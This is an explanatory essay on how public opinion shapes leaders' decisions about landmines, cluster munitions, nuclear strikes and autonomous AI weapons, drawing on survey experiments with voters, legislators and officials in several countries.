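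Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal from the landmine ban, in mid-April, according to The Guardian's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. On 19 June, Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw. Estonia's and Lithuania's had already approved withdrawal by then, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Finland votes to withdraw from landmine treaty, citing Russian threat*. A withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to resume making mines.

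Finnish citizens helped to start their country's withdrawal from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In late 2024 General Janne Jaakkola, the commander of the Finnish Defence Forces, said that Finland's security environment had changed since it joined the treaty in 2012. On 6 December campaigners launched a citizens' initiative for withdrawal. Militarnyi's *Signatures collected in Finland to lift ban on anti-personnel mines* reported that it soon passed the 50,000 signatures needed to send it to parliament. The prime minister did not announce his support for withdrawal until April 2025.

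Prominent figures in foreign and defence policy had signed the initiative, according to The European Correspondent's *We want our mines back*, so it was not purely a movement of ordinary voters. Fifty thousand people are also only about 1 percent of Finns. But the citizens who pressed parliament through the initiative wanted mines, and the lopsided vote suggests that few members feared losing their seats over the issue. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace research organisation, complained that the government had decided before a proper democratic debate, and argued that mines might add little to Finland's defence.

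Ministers in Poland and the Baltic states took the first formal step. Voters seem to have gone along with their leaders, but the order of events cannot show whether they agreed or were indifferent.

Governments may also have wanted to reassure voters. According to the article on ReliefWeb, the withdrawals were meant less to gain a new means of defence than to show that governments would do everything possible to resist an attack. If so, they were probably aimed partly at the public at home, and public opinion made leaving the treaty more attractive.

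### How strongly Americans object to different weapons

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026) reports a survey of how 1,046 Americans felt about six kinds of weapon, taken six months before Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. The respondents came from an online panel with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, so they were not a random sample. Each read a short description of every weapon and then imagined that Japan, an American ally, was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. In this scenario, the American military was considering attacking a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships.

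Respondents saw ten pairs of possible attacks. The attacks varied at random in target country, weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated their approval of each attack from 1 to 5 and chose one attack from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

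| Change to the attack | Average change in approval, on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
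| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent | +0.18 |

Approval ratings for cyber and conventional weapons differed so little that the gap could be due to chance. Respondents objected to cluster munitions, but much less than to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent would offset about three quarters of the objection to cluster munitions, but only a fifth of the objection to nuclear weapons.

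Attitudes to legal bans showed a similar gap. More than two thirds of respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. Allison and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that opposition to the transfer failed.

Fear of retaliation does not explain this ranking. Respondents thought that an attack with cluster munitions was the most likely to provoke a serious counterattack, but still approved of it more than a nuclear one.

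### Why the objections did not stop the transfers

The objection was mild, but that is only part of the explanation. Respondents in the experiment compared attacks whose chances of success and death tolls did not depend on the weapon. In July 2023, by contrast, refusing to send cluster shells would have left Ukraine with fewer shells. Someone who preferred conventional weapons in the experiment could therefore have supported the transfer without contradicting themselves.

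The experiment also left out some of the usual objections to cluster munitions. Respondents learned how many people an attack would kill, but not how many unexploded bombs it would leave behind. They judged an attack by American forces, whereas Biden was supplying a country that wanted to use the weapons on its own territory. The experiment did not include landmines, so it is only indirect evidence about the mine transfers and treaty withdrawals.

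Even voters who disapproved of sending cluster munitions had little reason to base their vote on it. When Quinnipiac University asked registered voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote for president, 31 percent chose the economy and 29 percent chose preserving democracy. The list did not include Ukraine or any other foreign policy issue. In the June poll by Ipsos, 67 percent of Americans said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported continuing aid to Ukraine. Biden, who was then running for re-election, could reasonably have expected to lose more votes by letting Ukraine run short of ammunition than by sending it cluster munitions.

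The objections to Biden's decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions also did not come mainly from his own supporters. Polling that Allison and colleagues cite found that more Democrats eventually backed the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it. Responsible Statecraft described cluster munitions as one of the few issues on which Biden's party resisted his Ukraine policy, but most House Democrats voted with him each time. Of the five conditions for public restraint, the first two held, since voters knew about the transfer and more objected than approved. Biden had seen the objections from Congress and campaigners, but he apparently gave them less weight than Ukraine's need for ammunition.

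### The countries that stayed

Defenders of the treaties can reply that these were unusual decisions, made by or for countries facing Russia. Most members of both treaties have stayed. The landmine treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Five countries had left, but Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined since the start of 2025.

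Other members objected only mildly to the withdrawals. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, a report by ICBL-CMC, the international campaign against both weapons, called their public reaction "relatively muted". At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the members expressed "regret". They were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The campaign's 2026 report nevertheless found that Ukraine was using mines.

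Many countries remain members, so the withdrawals have not spread, but this is weak evidence that voters restrain leaders. Most of these countries do not expect an invasion, so they give up little by renouncing these weapons. Norway is more informative because it also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. However, its government helped create both bans, so its leaders may have stayed out of conviction, without any pressure from voters.

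## What voters say they would accept: nuclear strikes and autonomous weapons

Americans in the survey by Allison and colleagues objected most to nuclear weapons, but every weapon in it was equally likely to succeed. A president would probably consider a nuclear strike only if it had an advantage over other weapons, such as ending a war sooner. Voters can restrain that president only if they would still object after learning of the advantage.

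Political scientists have tested this by describing imaginary wars to citizens and asking what they would accept. They have also asked about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once someone activates them.

### Nuclear strikes in imaginary wars

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, became a model for later experiments. In one part, Americans read a mock news report about a U.S. nuclear strike on an Al Qaeda atomic bomb laboratory in Syria, which included a Red Cross estimate of 1,000 dead. According to Schwartz, who later adapted the design, this research showed that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if it offered a military advantage.

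People could approve of that strike and still reject most others, because it stopped terrorists from getting a bomb and did not deliberately target civilians. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a harder case, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and will win, but a ground campaign would kill about 20,000 Americans. The president can instead end the war by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city.

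Just over 59 percent of respondents said they would support a decision to drop a nuclear bomb, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Fewer wanted the president to make that decision; in the version with two million deaths, almost half did (Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*).

Respondents had motives besides saving American soldiers. In another version of the scenario, the war could end without a nuclear strike if Ayatollah Khamenei remained Iran's spiritual leader. War on the Rocks reports that more than 40 percent of Americans would rather have killed 100,000 Iranians than accept these terms, and suggests that they wanted revenge.

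Schwartz repeated both scenarios in 2021 with online samples that matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. About 800 people read about a strike on an atomic laboratory, which in this version belonged to Islamic State. When the United States carried out the strike, 53.8 percent approved. About 900 others read about a war with Iran in which American forces had already destroyed Iran's air force and nuclear facilities. In this scenario, a strike would deliberately kill 100,000 civilians to make Iran surrender. When the United States was to carry it out, 53.7 percent approved.

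Schwartz also varied which country used the bomb. Americans approved of a French strike on the laboratory as readily as an American one, and about two fifths approved even when Russia or Pakistan carried it out. In a similar survey of more than 650 Indians, respondents were no less willing to approve of an American strike than an Indian one. Schwartz infers that officials who feared losing allies over a nuclear strike may have exaggerated the danger. But the Europeans who worried Eisenhower during the Korean War feared for their own survival, and neither the Americans nor the Indians surveyed were in that position.

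### If voters would approve

Researchers who find such high approval usually conclude that restraint must come from somewhere other than voters. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) draws this conclusion from the Iran experiment. Sagan told the university that Americans' support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

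Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues that because no taboo will reliably stop a president, the law should require the vice president to approve any nuclear first strike and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Schwartz chose the vice president because the president cannot fire that official.

The inference fits much of the historical record, including Eisenhower's discussions of the bomb in 1953. But these experiments measure what voters would accept, while leaders act on what they expect voters to accept, which can differ. Bundy and the JASON scientists, for example, expected nuclear use in Vietnam to meet strong opposition at home. A mistaken belief that voters would be appalled can still restrain leaders, and a president who learned of the survey results might feel freer to use nuclear weapons.

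Surveys from the past decade also cannot show what Americans would have tolerated in earlier wars. In early 1968, most Americans opposed using atomic weapons in Vietnam, but the pollsters did not ask them to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against those of American troops.

### How firm the approval is

Support for a nuclear strike depends heavily on which question people are asked. Schwartz asked four questions of the Americans who read about a possible strike on Iran.

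| Question about the strike | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Would you approve if the government carried it out? | 53.7% |
| Would it be ethical? | About 43% |
| Would you prefer it to continuing the ground war? | 40.1% |
| Would you prefer it to withdrawing all the troops before Iran surrendered? | About a third |

The option of withdrawing addresses Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery's criticism that Sagan and Valentino had offered an unrealistic choice between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war. When people could also choose to leave, roughly two thirds chose withdrawal over a nuclear strike. This suggests that a majority would accept a strike without demanding one, so a president who held back would disappoint fewer people than the approval figure implies.

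Schwartz nonetheless regards approval as the more useful measure for policy, because leaders probably care less about what the public would have preferred beforehand. This is largely right for judging whether opinion restrains leaders, since voters can punish a president only for what he or she has done. But even at 53.7 percent approval, almost half the country would not approve. A president might reasonably find that politically dangerous, especially as the respondents had not seen any pictures of the victims.

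Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid information about how a nuclear attack would harm civilians reduced support for the attack. Carpenter and Montgomery reduced support by prompting people to think about ethical norms, and other researchers did so by describing environmental damage or by reporting that political leaders opposed the strike. According to Schwartz, reminding people that deliberately targeting civilians is illegal also lowers support. None of these prompts made people reject nuclear weapons absolutely.

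The prompts show that voters' objections depend partly on who speaks to them. During a war, a government would stress the soldiers it hoped to save. Voters would hear the legal and moral case against a strike beforehand only if someone outside the government, or a dissenter within it, knew about the plan and was willing to speak. They would mostly get detailed descriptions of the dead afterwards, when those might affect the next election or the decision to drop a second bomb.

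Voters also seem more reluctant when the enemy could strike back. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. But a president facing a nuclear-armed enemy already has a strong reason for restraint, so voters' opposition adds less to it. The Iran scenario is a better test of public opinion because the president has little to fear from retaliation, and opinion looks like a weaker restraint there.

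### Soldiers' lives and the choice of options

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, which surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024. The sample had almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats but was not random. Most respondents learned how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, a number that varied from 100 to 40,000. They then chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike.

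Only 13.8 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war when the scenario mentioned political tension and public opposition to the war but gave no number of American deaths. Support for the strike was 50 percent when the scenario put 40,000 American soldiers' lives at risk. If the strike would kill two million civilians, support rose less between the two scenarios, from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. About 70 percent of all choices favored the ground war. People who rejected the nuclear strike said that killing civilians was wrong, or feared that other countries would then use their own nuclear weapons.

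Few Americans would thus accept a nuclear strike because they were tired of a war, but many would if they expected heavy American losses. This weakens the case for relying on public opinion as a restraint, because a president would probably be most tempted to use the bomb in the kind of war in which voters objected least. Disapproval of poison gas fell similarly during the fighting on Okinawa.

A president's own supporters may also be more permissive than the country as a whole. In the same experiment, 43.5 percent of Republicans preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with similarly punitive views on other questions, such as the death penalty. Even so, a Republican president who used the bomb would offend a smaller share of their own party's voters than a Democratic president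 would.

The order in which people learned of their options also affected their choices. Half the respondents first considered only the strike that would kill two million, and 27.6 percent of them preferred it to the ground war. When they were then also offered a different target in the same city, where the bomb would kill 100,000, 40 percent chose one of the two nuclear strikes. The other half had considered the less deadly strike first, and when they faced the same three options, only 32.2 percent chose a nuclear strike. Some respondents explained that 100,000 deaths seemed acceptable compared with two million. A president who announced that he or she had rejected a much deadlier plan might win over some voters who would otherwise have objected.

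### Support for six military uses of AI

Almost everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, but far fewer people know what an army does with AI, so opinions about military AI are likely to be less settled. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos conducted it between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

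Respondents rated six uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), with 4 as the midpoint. The table's first column of figures weights each country equally.

| Use of AI | Average of nine countries | United States | Lowest and highest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.22 | Finland 5.04, China 5.50 |
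| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 5.15 | 5.15 | Britain 4.94, China 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | Britain 4.71, China 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | Britain 4.67, China 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | Britain 4.45, China 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | Britain 3.89, Taiwan 5.06 |

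People in every country were least comfortable with a fully autonomous system that kills, but the average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Removing the human mattered less when nobody would die, since people were almost as comfortable with the drones that disrupt communications as with the evacuation advice.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who objected strongly were less favourable to the fully autonomous system, but hardly less favourable to the six uses taken together. The best predictor of overall support was whether people thought AI would benefit society, followed by how willing they were to see their country use military force.

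People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military uses, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI but still want their own army to have it because rivals will. The survey cannot confirm this, but if it is true, warnings about the dangers of AI would not necessarily turn voters against military AI.

The averages may make the public look more permissive than it is. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who gave no rating at all tended to object more strongly than others to machines that kill, and to expect less benefit from AI. The survey also described the autonomous weapon mildly, as a "defense system" that attacked enemy units on a battlefield with no civilians in sight. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive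 weapon would have met more opposition.

These results suggest that voters would be reluctant to restrain the use of AI to find targets, as long as a human made the final decision. The American military reportedly used AI in this way in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Voters might object more to a weapon that needed no human approval, but even that objection looks moderate.

### Moral and practical objections to autonomous weapons

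Earlier polls had found more opposition to autonomous weapons. In a survey that Charli Carpenter reported in 2013, about 55 percent of Americans opposed them, and later surveys by Ipsos for Human Rights Watch found about 61 percent opposed across many countries. The pollsters asked for a general view of the weapons without describing a situation in which an army might use them.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2016 that this lack of context made the opposition look firmer than it was. In his experiments, Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. Carpenter objected that the design left out moral concerns. If an experiment gives people military reasons to accept a weapon but no moral reasons to reject it, their answers may only reflect the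 reasons they were given.

The dispute matters because people who oppose autonomous weapons for making mistakes may accept them once they improve, but improvement gives no reason to change their mind to those who think a machine should never decide to kill. Opponents give both practical and moral reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 percent of them said that such weapons would cross a moral line, and 53 percent said that they would be unaccountable. *Morally Opposed?* (2026), by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, makes a similar distinction. According to a summary by Jungherr and colleagues, some opposition comes from moral conviction about removing humans from decisions to kill, and some depends on how well the weapons work.

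In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tried to find out which concerns matter most. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village, and could send either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that chose its own targets. Neither drone put the force's soldiers at risk, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

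When respondents were not told how often each drone misidentified civilians, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous one. The odds of preferring it doubled when they learned that the two drones were equally accurate. The odds rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was somewhat more likely than the autonomous one to misidentify civilians, which implies that about 60 percent then preferred the autonomous drone. Making the piloted drone much less accurate than that had little further effect.

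This large shift supports Horowitz's view that opposition depends on the situation. Many people had evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would be less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

Accountability mattered less than the Ipsos survey suggests. Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not make the group more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths that such a drone caused, so people seem to recognise the problem without basing their choice on it.

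Carpenter's objection still has some force. Even when the autonomous drone was clearly more accurate, about a third of respondents wanted a human to choose the targets. Some wrote that humans have compassion, or that killing should be "done by human hands." Respondents who worried more about human dignity were more likely to prefer the piloted drone, although many of them set this concern aside when the autonomous drone would make fewer mistakes. Some people probably oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds even when they are more accurate, but in this scenario they were a minority.

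The respondents also had better information than voters would have in a war. They read that data from previous operations had established the error rates, and they had no reason to doubt it. In a war, those rates would come largely from the armed forces that wanted to use the weapon. A government could weaken public opposition by claiming that its system was more accurate than a human, and voters might not learn for months whether this was true. But a widely reported massacre by an autonomous weapon could quickly revive their objections.

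### What a general question about human control can show

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. A majority that large must include many Republicans and many Democrats. A politician who defended human control would therefore be taking a popular position, and a president would be unwise to announce that AI was now making military decisions by itself.

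It is much harder to tell from such a question what people would accept in a war. In the nine-country survey, Americans' average agreement with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7. The same sample gave an average of 4.31 to a system that would destroy enemy units with no human intervention, which leans slightly towards calling it appropriate. Many people must have endorsed the principle and then tolerated an exception to it.

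A general question also leaves out the disadvantages of human control. In a war, the government might say that waiting for human approval would get soldiers killed, or that the enemy's weapons were reacting faster. Horowitz's experiments suggest that such arguments would persuade some people. The poll cannot show how many, or whether the rest would care enough to vote against a president they otherwise supported.

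People may mean different things by "human control". Some may want an officer to examine the evidence for each target, while others may be satisfied if a commander can switch the system off. A government could tell both groups that a human approves every strike, even if the approving officer has only a few seconds to look at each one.

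## Experiments on legislators and officials

Surveys of voters don't include the leaders who choose which weapons to use, and historical records seldom show whether public opinion changed those leaders' decisions.

Experiments on decision-makers avoid that problem. Researchers describe the same crisis to many legislators or officials, tell some of them that the public wants force and others that it doesn't, and compare their answers. Researchers assign the versions at random, so people who already agree with the public should be about equally common in both groups. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the information about public opinion caused the difference.

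### The Knesset and a raid into Lebanon

In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with a hypothetical crisis. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists came out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to attack a Jewish town and take hostages back to Lebanon. Israeli soldiers caught some of them, but others escaped, and several soldiers were wounded. The government was considering whether to send special forces and aircraft to attack the terrorists' bases inside Lebanon.

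In the scenario, the security establishment disagreed about the raid. Supporters thought it would punish the terrorists, reduce the threat from the tunnels and deter future attacks. Opponents expected Israeli casualties, retaliation against Israeli cities and escalation into a large war. Some members then read that the public strongly supported an attack, and the rest read that it strongly opposed one. Each version cited polls in which more than 75 percent of voters held the view it reported, and described citizens demonstrating and writing to their representatives.

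Members who read that the public favoured an attack were more willing to support it. Everyone had seen the same military arguments, so those arguments cannot explain the difference. But the experts were divided, which made it easy for members to go either way. The experiment does not show whether public demand could outweigh military advice against using a weapon, such as the advice Churchill received against using gas in 1944.

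The researchers ran the survey in the summer of 2015. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, they found contact details for 288 people who had served in the Knesset since 1996, including all 120 sitting members, and 87 answered. About three quarters of those 87 had left the Knesset, so the response rate was roughly 39 percent among former members and 18 percent among sitting ones.

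Former members have no seat to lose, so their answers may understate the pressure on a politician in office. They did have relevant experience, since 43 percent of all respondents had been ministers or deputy ministers. Left-wing parties were overrepresented, with 40 percent of the sample compared with 26 percent of everyone eligible. Jewish religious parties were underrepresented, with 4 percent compared with 17 percent. These imbalances could skew the results if politicians in those parties respond differently to public pressure.

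With only about 43 people in each group, a ten-percentage-point difference could easily arise by chance, and only a difference of about 20 points or more would stand out clearly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that public opinion influenced members than of how much it did. The 21 or so sitting members are too few to analyse separately with any confidence.

The experiment also had no control group that read nothing about public opinion, so it cannot show whether public opposition held back members who wanted to attack or public support encouraged members who had doubts. Only the first effect would be constraint in the strict sense.

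### Why members might follow the public

The researchers also asked members about two general situations, one in which a government went to war despite strong public opposition and one in which a government stayed out of a war the public strongly wanted. For each, members rated how likely the government was to lose support in the polls, struggle to win backing for its other policies, lose seats in an early election, or fall. They expected defying the public to hurt the government politically.

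Asking about both situations was sensible because voters can punish restraint as well as force. In 1945, Hull and Byrnes feared that voters would do so if the United States offered Japan lenient terms.

The political damage members expected suggests that they followed the public out of prudence, but the survey was anonymous, so their answers couldn't lose them votes. Some may have followed the public because they thought elected representatives should. Others may have reasoned that a country can't sustain a long conflict that its people oppose. A leader who forgoes a raid for either reason does so because of what voters think, so public opinion can restrain leaders even when they don't fear losing votes.

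Other experiments had similar results. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that British members of parliament responded to public opinion about the use of force. In a 2021 study of military advice, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that officers did too, although they are not elected.

Lin-Greenberg's finding makes the archives harder to interpret. If officers adjust their advice to what they think the public will accept, public opinion can influence a decision before it reaches the president, and the president's papers may show only a military recommendation. The Joint Chiefs' staff mentioned the likely public reaction when they listed ways to frighten Hanoi in 1969, but an officer who had the same worry and wrote only about targets would leave no record of it. Some of the restraint that historians attribute to military judgment may therefore have been a response to public opinion, though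 nobody can tell how much.

### Electing hawks or doves

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo also tested selection, the influence voters have by choosing leaders. In March 2016 they showed Israeli citizens four pairs of imaginary parties. Each description gave the party's economic, security and religious policies, whether it was one of the three largest parties, and its leader's gender, political experience and military service. The features varied at random, so a party with a "definitely dovish" security policy might be led by a senior officer. To check whether respondents had read carefully, the survey first asked them to identify the features the two parties shared. Respondents then rated each party from 0 to 10 and said which they would vote for.

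The researchers ran similar surveys in the United States in April and September 2017, with candidates instead of parties. In both countries, security policy affected people's choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience.

This supports the idea that voters can influence wars by choosing between hawks and doves, as Americans may have done in 1964. It is weaker evidence that they can influence the choice of particular weapons. The Israeli parties had a general attitude to security, but no position on landmines or on who may order a nuclear strike. Respondents also had an accurate description of each party. Voters are less able to choose a policy by choosing a candidate when the candidate misdescribes it, as Johnson did in 1964 when he misled them about who controlled nuclear weapons.

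### Nuclear strikes on Iran and North Korea

Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested whether public opinion would influence officials' decisions about nuclear strikes. They surveyed British members of parliament, as well as British and American government employees in policy roles. Each participant considered three situations, and the researchers varied how much the public supported nuclear strikes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* summarises the findings.

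| Scenario | What participants judged | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|---|
| Iran carries out a chemical attack | Whether their country should use nuclear weapons first, and whether it would | Participants were more likely to endorse a strike and to expect one |
| North Korea carries out a nuclear strike | Whether their country should retaliate with nuclear weapons | British government employees were affected. The effect on American employees and British members of parliament was not statistically significant |
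| India threatens Pakistan with nuclear weapons | Whether the threat was credible | All three groups found the threat more credible |

The Iranian scenario is the most useful for judging whether voters restrain leaders, because Iran had no nuclear weapons in it. Officials therefore did not have to fear nuclear retaliation or respond to a nuclear attack. But Iran had already used chemical weapons, which many people consider almost as bad as nuclear ones. A leader who wanted to use a nuclear weapon only to shorten a conventional war, as in the Iran experiments on voters, would have a weaker justification, and officials might need more public support before they agreed.

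Officials who learned that the public favoured a strike became more willing to endorse one, so officials who learn of weak support will be less willing than if support were strong. Smetana and colleagues therefore describe public opinion as both an enabling and a constraining force. Its effect in a real crisis depends on what officials assume before they see any polls. A poll showing approval would remove a restraint if they had expected people to be horrified, and a poll showing opposition would add one if they had expected approval.

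The effect on what officials expected their leaders to do may matter as much as the effect on the officials' own preferences. An adviser who thinks a president would never order an unpopular strike has little reason to propose one, so the option might never reach the president.

The result for India has some bearing on Nixon's claim that protesters undercut his 1969 ultimatum to North Vietnam. If outsiders find a nuclear threat more credible when the public at home supports it, visible opposition could weaken the threat. The evidence is indirect, since British and American officials were judging India from a distance, while Hanoi was judging a government already bombing its forces.

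### First use and retaliation

Smetana and colleagues suggest that officials' considerations change once another country has broken the nuclear taboo. Lauren Sukin, one of the researchers, says in Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* that strategy and military doctrine may then dominate their thinking.

This is plausible, because nuclear powers prepare to retaliate. They threaten to answer a nuclear attack in kind, and officials may fear that failing to do so would invite another. Eisenhower authorised some retaliation in advance, which left no time to consider what voters thought. Using nuclear weapons first is much more of a choice, so officials have more reason to ask whether the public would support it.

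Part of the difference could also be statistical. If most officials would retaliate whatever the public thought, information about public opinion could change only a few minds. A statistically insignificant result also does not show that the effect was zero, particularly in surveys of legislators, which are usually small. It is still odd that public opinion affected British government employees in the North Korean scenario but had no clear effect on British members of parliament. If fear of losing an election were the main reason for following the public, the elected politicians should have responded more.

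Florian Eblenkamp, who works for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, disputed the study on social media and then in a written response. Herzog (2026), one of the study's four authors, replied in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*. They disagreed about the study's academic merits and its policy implications, and Herzog also argued for keeping analysis separate from advocacy. The institute that published the exchange introduced it in *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*.

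Sukin thinks public education and messages reinforcing the norm against nuclear use may help restrain governments. But the study's results also imply that a government could make its own officials more willing to strike by first campaigning for public support. American officials had proposed such campaigns during the Second World War and the Korean War.

### How leaders misread the public

In all these experiments, the researchers told officials what the public thought. Outside an experiment, officials have to work this out for themselves, and they are often wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 American adults. The leaders came from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. The leaders estimated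 how many Americans held particular views, such as support for arming Ukraine or for using troops to stop a genocide, and the researchers compared these estimates with the public's answers.

Leaders estimated public support accurately on only one of the 24 questions, the one about using force to protect the oil supply. Across all 24, the correlation between their estimates and the public's actual views was 0.06, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. In four earlier studies of domestic issues, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

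The mistakes were also mostly in one direction. On average, 80 percent of leaders underestimated support for policies that deepened U.S. involvement in the world, and 93 percent overestimated support for policies that reduced it.

Kertzer and colleagues explain these mistakes with a model in which people guess a group's opinion by combining their own view with a stereotype of the group:

estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

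Here D is how similar the guesser feels to the group, from 0 to 1. The closer someone feels to the group, the more they rely on their own view rather than the stereotype. Foreign policy leaders tend to see ordinary voters as quite unlike themselves, and they stereotype the public as inward-looking and resentful of paying for problems abroad.

The surveys provide evidence against this explanation. Leaders who favoured an internationalist policy underestimated its popularity, as did those who opposed it. If leaders had simply assumed that the public agreed with them, the policy's supporters would have overestimated its popularity.

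A 2018 experiment showed the same pattern in a decision about war. In the scenario, an African dictatorship had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. Half the participants read that NATO supported military action to drive the invaders out, and the other half that NATO opposed it. They then said whether they would support sending American forces and estimated how many Americans would.

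| | NATO supports action | NATO opposes action |
|---|---|---|
| How far leaders underestimated public support | 43 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| Extra error among leaders with a strong isolationist stereotype of the public, compared with those with a weak one | 13 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

NATO's support raised the public's approval by 19 percentage points, but leaders' estimates of that approval rose by only 4. Ordinary Americans also underestimated public approval, but by about 15 points less than the leaders did. Elected officials were no more accurate than the other leaders, even though their jobs depend on voters.

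These findings change what the Knesset experiment implies. Politicians may respond strongly to what they believe the public wants, even if that belief has little connection to what people tell pollsters. Voters could then restrain a leader from doing something they would have accepted. Kertzer and colleagues cite research finding that worry about public opposition drove George H. W. Bush's 1992 decision not to send peacekeeping troops to Bosnia, although polls showed fairly high support for sending them. This is constraint through anticipated reaction, but it would be misleading to say that voters got what they wanted.

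It is less clear how leaders misjudge opinion about particular weapons. Kertzer and colleagues studied attitudes to involvement abroad, and mention nuclear weapons only to suggest that leaders' beliefs about public opinion may matter more than public opinion itself. Bundy's belief that Americans would condemn nuclear use in Vietnam looks like the same kind of mistake when compared with recent surveys on Iran, but those surveys came half a century later and described a different war. The leaders in the study also included many people outside government. A president has private pollsters and may judge public opinion better than a professor or journalist.

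More polling might not correct leaders' mistakes about public opinion, since people tend to believe polls that fit their stereotypes. Wartime polls are also seldom as clear as those in the Knesset scenario. Americans were much more evenly divided over sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and a leader who wanted to use the atomic bomb in Korea in 1951 could have found a poll to justify it. Public opinion therefore probably has less effect in a real war than in an experiment that removes all doubt about what people want.

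### Officials who are more reluctant than voters

The scholars whom Schwartz calls nuclear norm optimists think that support for using nuclear weapons is low among both the public and policymakers. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found low support only among the policymakers. In parallel experiments, the American public was willing to support nuclear use, while military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

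Logan attributes the gap to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and seldom thinking about them. Members of the public who knew more, or who considered the subject important, answered more like the officers and were less likely to support a strike. Public approval might therefore shrink if a crisis lasted long enough for people to learn more and think harder about what a nuclear strike would do.

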